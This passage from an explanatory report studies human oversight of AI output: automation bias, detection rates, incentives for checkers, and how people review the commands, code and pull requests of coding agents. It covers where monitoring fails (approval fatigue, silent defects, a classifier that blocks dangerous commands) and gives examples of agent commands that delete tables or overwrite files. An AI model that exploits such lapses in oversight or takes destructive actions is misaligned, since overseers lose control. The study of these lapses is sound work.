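Selective inspection should reduce this problem, because a clerk who reads handwritten claims finds an error in about one in four. Random audits of ordinary claims should make it worse. If she notices only half of the errors in those audits, the manager needs 120 clean checks instead of 75 to be confident that the error rate is no higher than 5%. The size of the effect may differ in an office, since comparing two amounts is more systematic than scanning a picture.

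A checker who sees the system's answer first may anchor on it, keeping her own judgment too close to it. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists rated how suspicious each of 40 mammograms looked after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of these suggested ratings wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists were right on about 80% of the scans with correct suggestions and 20% of those with wrong ones. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The correct suggestions probably raised accuracy too, so these drops overstate how much the wrong ones lowered it compared with working alone.

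Finally, even a checker who pays close attention may not know enough to recognise the error. The warnings that Cabrera and colleagues tested helped people with woodpeckers, which they could tell apart, but did not clearly help them with fake hotel reviews. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people working alone were right only 19.3% of the time on 76 questions that an AI system got wrong.

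### Sending doubtful cases with the system's answer

Those 76 questions come from a test of a common plan, in which a system handles the cases it is confident about and people handle the rest. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, questions on science, long texts, searchable facts and suspicious AI behaviour, then selected the ones on which it was least confident. The final test used 122 of these questions, 46 of which the model had answered correctly.

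Some participants answered without help. Others saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. In a further condition, the model split each question into smaller ones and people supplied answers to the parts it was unsure about. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5 | 19.3 | 28.4 |
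| People shown the model's top two answers | 60.9 | 24.6 | 38.3 |
| People answering parts of the question | 35.8 | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Model alone | 100 | 0 | 37.7 |

Seeing the two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People adopted one of the model's suggestions 77% of the time when its main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

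The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to verify, for example when a reader could use them to know what to look for in a long text. They did harm on tedious questions, where people seem to have used them to avoid working through the problem. People also tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from −2.2 to +12.7 points, so people may have benefited there too.

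People did better with the system's answers than without them, so the study doesn't show that a team should hide those answers. But it does show that a person may add very little to the system. The model alone got 46 of the 122 questions right, and people who saw its answers averaged 46.7. Participants without help took about three minutes per question, and at that pace reviewing all 122 would take about six hours and produce less than one additional right answer.

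A manager could easily miss this if she only compared people with and without the system's answers, because accuracy would rise by 10 points. To see it, she would have to compare the reviewed answers with the system's own, and count separately the wrong answers people corrected and the right ones they spoiled. Agarwal and colleagues found similar evidence in their fact-checking experiment, where seeing the AI's probabilities hardly helped people with uncertain statements.

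People's independent answers could still help if the team knew when to use them. Choosing correctly each time between the model's answer and the majority answer of people working alone would have given 53.3% accuracy on these questions. But nobody had a way to choose that well. Across the full set of 952 test questions, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%, and the best rule based on confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have corrected far more of the scientific answers.

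### Whether a better system makes checking worse

A more accurate system gives a checker less to find and less reason to look. Whether total errors rise depends on how fast her detection probability falls. If she checks every output, the share that remains wrong is *p*(1 − *d*), where *p* is the system's error rate and *d* is her detection probability. An improved system reduces errors as long as

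new *p* × (1 − new *d*) < old *p* × (1 − old *d*).

Suppose the system's error rate falls from 5% to 2%. Before the change, the checker noticed 80% of errors, so 1% of outputs stayed wrong. If she now notices 60%, only 0.8% stay wrong, an improvement even though she is less vigilant. If she notices only 40%, 1.2% stay wrong, which is worse than before the system improved. If the system's error rate fell below 1%, fewer outputs would stay wrong than before even if she stopped checking.

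#### The recruiter experiment

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each one read 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew their actual ability. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with a system that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and the instructions stated the system's accuracy. Recruiters first judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they were right, and then judged 32 without feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

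Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application and followed the AI less automatically than those with the 85% system. Dell'Acqua reports that they were also more accurate, and that experienced recruiters accounted for the difference.

*Human-AI collaboration*, a critical blog post by Collins (2024), estimates from the paper's results that recruiters were right about whether to interview 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. The two AI groups were therefore almost equal on that decision. The weaker system had a statistically significant advantage only on a score that also counted recruiters' confidence, and there only barely. Besides differing in accuracy, the systems were described differently, one as having performed "very well" and the other "well", and this wording may have influenced how hard people worked.

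Collins's main objection is that the recruiters with the better system overrode it too often. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have overridden at least an eighth of the system's correct recommendations. The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort with a better system, but weak evidence that the lower effort caused the errors. It gives an employer more reason to take recruiters off this narrow task than to give them a less accurate system.

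#### When less checking is a rational choice

Dell’Acqua's theoretical model shows how a better system could do harm even if people behave sensibly. A recruiter sees the AI's score and works out the chance that the candidate is good. She can then make sure by paying a cost *C*, measured against a value of 1 for a right decision. She does so only if that chance lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Suppose half of the candidates are good and *C* is 0.2. His formulas then give:

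| Accuracy of the AI alone | Share of cases she checks | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 87.5% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 97% | 6% | 1.2% |

Improving the AI from 65% to 75% nearly triples the errors, because the human stops checking many cases before the AI is good enough to decide them. Improving it further reduces the errors again, even though she checks less and less. In the model, every check reveals the truth. If her checks were less reliable, giving them up would add fewer errors.

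*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) describes how AI advice can stop a person from gathering information that would have improved her decision. In its example, a treatment is worth +3 for severe patients (10% of patients), +1 for low-risk patients (30%) and −3 for a third group (60%). Without AI, a doctor finds it worthwhile to run some tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average. The tests cost her 0.244, which leaves 0.120.

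An AI system then identifies the severe patients perfectly, and the doctor treats them. Treatment would harm two-thirds of the others, and she no longer finds it worthwhile to test for the low-risk patients who would benefit. Her decisions are now worth 0.300 per patient, 17.6% less than before. Her patients are worse off on average, although she is better off because she no longer bears the burden of testing.

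Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states, such as a claim being right or wrong. That seems to contradict Dell'Acqua's model, in which a candidate is simply good or not, but the two models make different assumptions about the effort of checking. Chen and colleagues assume that a person who is nearly sure can settle her remaining doubt with little effort, while Dell'Acqua's recruiter needs the same effort however sure she is. Dell'Acqua's assumption fits the office better, because comparing a claim with its form takes the clerk the same time whatever she believed beforehand.

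A worker may also use the time she saves to complete more projects. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides her hours among projects. Each one takes a fixed set-up time *t*₀, after which she spends time *t* reviewing and correcting the AI's attempt. The chance of success is

1 − (AI's failure rate) × *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>.

Suppose set-up takes one hour and she has 100 hours. Without AI, the failure rate in the formula is 1 and she does the work herself. The model gives:

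| | Hours per project after set-up | Projects | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.15 | 47 | 32 | 15 |
| AI right 26% of the time, and she knows it | 0.69 | 59 | 37 | 22 |
| AI right 26% of the time, but she believes 50% | 0 | 100 | 26 | 74 |

A worker with accurate beliefs spends less time on each project and completes more of them successfully. If she overestimates the AI badly enough, she stops reviewing and achieves less than she would without it. Qi and Wang find that underestimating the AI only makes the gains smaller. But they count successes and not the damage from failures. In the second row she has five more successes and seven more failures, which would be a worse result overall if a failure meant a wrong diagnosis.

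#### What it costs to keep people vigilant

Paying workers to stay alert may cost an employer more as the system improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Modern systems fail rarely and unpredictably, so a worker who doesn't check will usually get the same results as one who does.

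The rarer the errors, the larger the bonus needed to get the clerk to check. Suppose the claims office can't see whether she has checked a claim, only whether the payment was right, and it can't fine her, so it offers a bonus for each right payment. A check takes $2 of effort and raises the chance of a right payment by 0.8*p*, where *p* is the error rate. The bonus must therefore be at least 2 / (0.8*p*), which is $8.33 when the error rate is 30%, $50 when it is 5% and $250 when it is 1%. She would collect the bonus on nearly every claim, so at an error rate of 1% the office would pay about $250 a claim for checks that each take $2 of effort. Each check would be worth only $40 even if a missed error cost $5,000.

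### What helps checkers notice errors

A team can ask the checker to decide before she sees the system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They also tested making people wait for the AI's advice or request it. Their 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace to make meals healthier. These measures reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

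Deciding first can also make people stick to their own answer. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who estimated each defendant's risk first and then saw advice on every case rejected most of the advice. Xu and colleagues found that some people who had formed a strong opinion from reading a long text rejected a correct suggestion. Deciding first takes about as long as doing the task without the system, so it makes most sense for a few high-stakes cases.

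Planting errors can measure how often a checker catches them, and perhaps improve her detection. Airport X-ray machines can insert images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags and show the screener afterwards whether she noticed them. The claims office could put 50 known errors among the clerk's claims over a few weeks and remove any she missed before payment. If she caught 40, the manager would estimate her detection probability at 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%.

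Planted errors also make errors less rare. In a 2007 study, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. But each planted error uses up a check. If 20 of the office's 100 checks go to planted errors, the clerk's detection rate on the other 80 has to rise by a quarter to make up for it, for example from 50% to 62.5%, or from 80% to 100%. An office can also plant only the kinds of error it knows about, so a good score on planted errors doesn't prove that the clerk would notice a new kind.

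Shorter shifts address fatigue. In Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported when it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Alternating half-hours of watching and rest prevented most of the decline. Checking claims is more varied than watching a pointer, so an office should compare the share of errors its own checkers catch early and late in a shift before it changes their hours.

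Better incentives should help when people could notice errors but don't find it worth the effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) identifies badly designed incentives as one cause of overreliance. A bonus for accuracy isn't always enough, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters had one. Planting errors can make incentives cheaper because the office knows where the planted errors are. If one claim in ten contains a planted error and the clerk earns $25 for each one she catches, careful checking earns her an average of $2 a claim, enough to cover her effort. The $25 bonus is far less than the $250 bonus in the earlier example. The office would also have to discourage her from reporting errors that aren't there.

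A second checker helps if she notices errors the first one misses. After one check, a handwritten claim still has a 6% chance of being wrong. If she also catches 80% of the remaining errors, her check saves $2.40 and costs $2. If those errors are hard for everyone to spot and she catches only 40% of them, her check saves $1.20, which is less than it costs.

Combining independent judgments can improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues' unassisted participants were individually right 43.5% of the time across the full test, while their majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. People who have all seen the same wrong suggestion judge less independently, and each may count on the others to look closely. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. A second clerk should therefore work without seeing the first clerk's verdict.

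### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws assume that a person will catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others required that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, or that their oversight be "meaningful".

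Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They have also tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's advice doesn't solve the problem either, because some experiments found that explanations made people trust the advice more even when it was wrong.

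Green argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail to help, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use and shift the blame for its errors from the agency's leaders to front-line staff. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, for instance, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. Green doubts that either safeguard would correct the score's errors. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) similarly argues that users of AI agents have to act as the safety mechanism without the authority or resources to supervise them.

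The strongest evidence against a broad version of this argument comes from child protection. Green acknowledges a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. In the later experiment by Grimon and Mills, teams knew what their risk score left out, and the researchers estimate that they did better than the algorithm would have alone. Green's examples from policing and the courts show that discretion alone doesn't produce such results.

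Defenders of human oversight can also argue that it has purposes besides accuracy, since a person can listen to someone's circumstances and answer for the decision. Green accepts that some decisions need human judgment for this reason, but argues that algorithms change how people weigh the evidence. In simulated court decisions, seeing a risk score made participants give more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

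Another reply is that better training and design could give overseers the abilities they lack. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that the bias persisted after training and instructions to verify. The evidence is more encouraging for having overseers decide before they see the algorithm's answer and for planting errors for them to catch, although most of it comes from laboratory tasks.

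Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and get public approval before using it. He doesn't propose letting algorithms decide alone. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, he says, the agency should improve it or stop using it. An agency could apply that test separately to each region where a system is weak. The claims office might keep the system for typed claims but have clerks process handwritten ones without it, if planted errors showed that the clerks missed most of its mistakes on those claims.

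## Checking long outputs and the work of AI agents

The insurance office's claims arrive as 1,000 separate cases, so the manager can count them, group them and choose which to open. A 40-page report, a program or a long series of actions by an AI agent isn't already separated into cases, so the person responsible has to divide it into pieces before she can decide which to check. The pieces also depend on one another, so an error near the start may make everything after it wrong. Reading it all closely may take her as long as doing the work herself.

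### What to treat as one piece

Suppose a report makes 200 factual claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and its recommendation depends on five of them. The chance that at least one of those five is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. A reviewer with time to check only five claims should check those five, because missing an error in them would do the most harm. If she picked five claims at random, there would be an 88% chance that none of them mattered to the recommendation.

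Checking claim by claim can find false statements but not omissions. In the experiment with management consultants, the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. A recommendation that ignored them could have been wrong without containing a false sentence. To find that kind of error, a reviewer has to start from the sources and check whether the report used the relevant details.

Checking the command an agent is about to run is the obvious way to oversee its actions, but it can miss damage because a command can be exactly what the user asked for and still do harm. In one example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user tells a coding agent to deploy a project by running a certain tool, which also overwrites one of the project's source files. In another, a command that updates a database also deletes three tables.

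The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and judging a short report of its effects. In the database example, the report shows the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes (roughly 150 words), while the full record was 62.5 kilobytes (about 10,000 words). A second AI model judged the reports in these tests, but a person could also read 150 words before approving a command.

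### Where to check a twenty-step task

Suppose an agent reconciles the insurance office's monthly payments in 20 steps, and each step is right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole task is right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

Assume for now that the reviewer notices every error and that an error spoils all later steps. If she checks only the result, she has to send the whole task back whenever she finds an error. If she also checks after steps 7 and 14, the agent has to redo only the steps since the previous check.

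| | Check the result only | Check after steps 7, 14 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps run | 24.5 | 21.4 |
| Average number of checks | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The two intermediate checks save about three steps of work and require about two more checks, so they are worthwhile if a check takes less work than one and a half steps. They save far more work when the steps are less reliable. If each step were right only 95% of the time, the agent would run 56 steps on average with a single check and 28 with three. Checking in stages would then be worthwhile even if each check took as much work as 19 steps.

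In this example, intermediate checks don't make the final result more accurate, because the reviewer would have caught every error at the end anyway. They can improve accuracy if errors are easier to notice in a short stretch of work. If she catches 60% of wrong results when she reviews all 20 steps together, about 8% of the tasks she accepts will be wrong. If reviewing six or seven steps at a time lets her catch 80% of wrong stretches, that share falls to about 4%. If she still catches only 60%, splitting up the review barely improves accuracy.

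The assumption that errors are independent also matters. In 20-step tasks, a 1% error rate per step could mean that the agent misunderstands one request in a hundred and gets every step of that task wrong. Then 99% of tasks would be right, and the best place to check would be the plan, before the first step. At the other extreme, if no two errors fell in the same task, only 80% of tasks would be right. A team needs to know how errors cluster before it decides where to put the checks.

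Some actions need a check beforehand because nobody can undo them, such as sending an email to a customer. There may not be many. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, or one in 125. (The company's own model, Claude, made the classifications.)

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that users of 5 of the 30 agents it examined could not easily step in until the agent had finished. A user of such an agent can check the request before it starts and the result afterwards, so shorter tasks are better when early errors are likely.

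In practice, people seem to do most of their checking after the agent stops. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message. They objected to the result after about 46% of turns, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users could not rely on it to point out what to check.

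### Defects that pass the tests

Automated tests can cover a long program with little human attention, but a pass shows only that the program did what the tests checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when an agent's code passes its tests but is still wrong.

The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect that passed the supplied tests, and one with a visible defect that failed them. The failed tests came with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants had to get the tests to pass before submitting their work, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

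The researchers recorded whether participants fixed each defect, what they typed and ran, and what they asked the agent. Smart glasses tracked their gaze, and a watch measured their heart rate and breathing. After each task, participants rated how thoroughly they had checked and how confident they were in the result.

Participants readily recognised the visible failures, which came with a message describing the problem. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

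In one task, the program had to total each gym member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got towards such a test:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
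| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.)

Nearly all participants did some checking, but in 23 tasks it was generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. Participants who produced evidence of the defect usually recognised it, so help deciding what to test might have benefited participants most. A reviewer could write at least one test for each requirement, though the study didn't try this.

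Watching people check revealed little about how well they did it. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent more of their time not typing in the successful tasks (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Most differences in eye movements disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared successes and failures by the same person. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successes from failures.

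Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Success also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of those checks exposed the defect. All participants saw their results, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from feedback and how much from practice.

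A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this result is tentative. The overall figure of 39% also depends on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

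### What to leave to programs and other models

Some errors are easier for a program to find than for a person. Baumann and colleagues scanned code changes with Semgrep, a tool that detects known security weaknesses. Changes written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 suspected weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. A reviewer would have to read more than 2,000 lines of the agents' code, on average, to find one. A team can run the same scan on every change and have its reviewers concentrate on mistakes that scans don't cover.

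A second model can make judgments that are hard to reduce to a fixed test, such as whether a command looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares such a model with people. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead, and blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

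The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode missed only six of the commands that testers rejected, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, hardly more than auto mode alone.

This is a company's test of its own product, and the testers had none of their own work at risk. It also covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. The classifier would not help with most of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, because a program that ignores refunds isn't dangerous to run. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

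Teams that use a second model to review code need to know whether it finds real errors, but this is hard to judge from what happens to the code afterwards. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that pull requests written by bots and reviewed by GitHub's Copilot were about 21% less likely to merge at any given time than pull requests Copilot didn't review. Copilot may have found faults in the pull requests it reviewed, or they may have been worse to begin with.

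### Whether experienced users know when to look

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy shows that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without approving individual actions, but they also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

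Anthropic suggests that new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have learned through practice to inspect selectively. But the company also mentions other explanations. Claude Code's default settings pushed new users towards approving every action, so some of the change may reflect people finding the setting they preferred. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks that needed more help. And people who had a bad experience may have stopped using the agent before reaching 750 sessions.

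An interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Suppose two users each see 1,000 turns, 100 of which contain an error, and each interrupts on 90 turns, a rate of 9%. One has learned where the agent fails, and 60 of her interruptions fall on turns with errors. The other interrupts at random, and only 9 of his interruptions do.

People interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, which suggests that many interruptions have little to do with errors. Claude estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions on the public interface, but only 67% of the most complex.

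The evidence for habit is stronger when people approve individual commands. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because 97% of the requests could be harmless. The experiment with testers is better evidence, because they rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

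The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some may have changed their minds about what they wanted, but they can hardly be approving plans by reflex. They seem to have learned that plans deserve more attention than commands, but there is little sign that they can pick out the few commands that matter from a long series of harmless ones.

If an agent adapts to its user, it matters whether the user approves its work out of habit or after judging it. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that uses a person's past approvals, edits and corrections to decide when to ask for her input. If she approved everything out of habit, the agent might stop asking about things she ought to check. Its developers have not yet tested it in a controlled study.

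*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that organisations test reviewers with planted errors and record how long they take on each request and how often they edit or reject a proposal. These records can show a manager that approval has become a formality.

### What a flat revert rate leaves out

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which left far more output to check. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. A manager could read these figures as proof that review still worked.

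The merge rate says little, because reviewers who approve everything will produce a high one. The revert rate depends on three things: how many defective changes developers submit, how many of those reviewers catch, and how many of the rest somebody later notices and undoes. Here are three ways for 1,000 pull requests to lead to the same number of reverts:

| | Defective when submitted | Caught in review | Merged with a defect | Later reverted |
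|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Better code, weaker review | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Same code, weaker review, fewer defects noticed later | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

Reviewers catch 60% of defects in the first row and 20% in the other two. In the second row, the code is better, so users are no worse off and the decline in reviewing doesn't show. In the third, twice as many defects reach users as in the first. That could happen if fewer people had read the code and so fewer could recognise when it was malfunctioning.

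Developers can also repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. However, in the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature. The researchers take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is a weaker claim than that review stayed effective.

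After adjusting for size, author and month, AI-authored changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Reviewers therefore did not approve them more readily, and the decline in human review seems to have affected the company's code generally.

Evidence from other organisations also suggests that who wrote a change matters as much to whether people review it as whether AI was used. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of those with no trace of AI, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those with one. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among the heaviest users of coding agents, the review rate was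 only about 50% in early 2024, before any of the pull requests showed signs of AI. It later fell below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout, so much of this group's shortfall predates the agents.

Reviewers who know the code may not prioritize their checking sensibly either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Pull requests from contributors with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although they would probably need more checking.

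The company could measure its reviewers' effectiveness more directly by auditing a random sample of changes merged before and after the target. Experienced engineers who didn't know the merge dates could examine each change closely for defects. The audit would show whether more defects were getting through, but the company would also have to plant defects to measure how many the reviewers catch.
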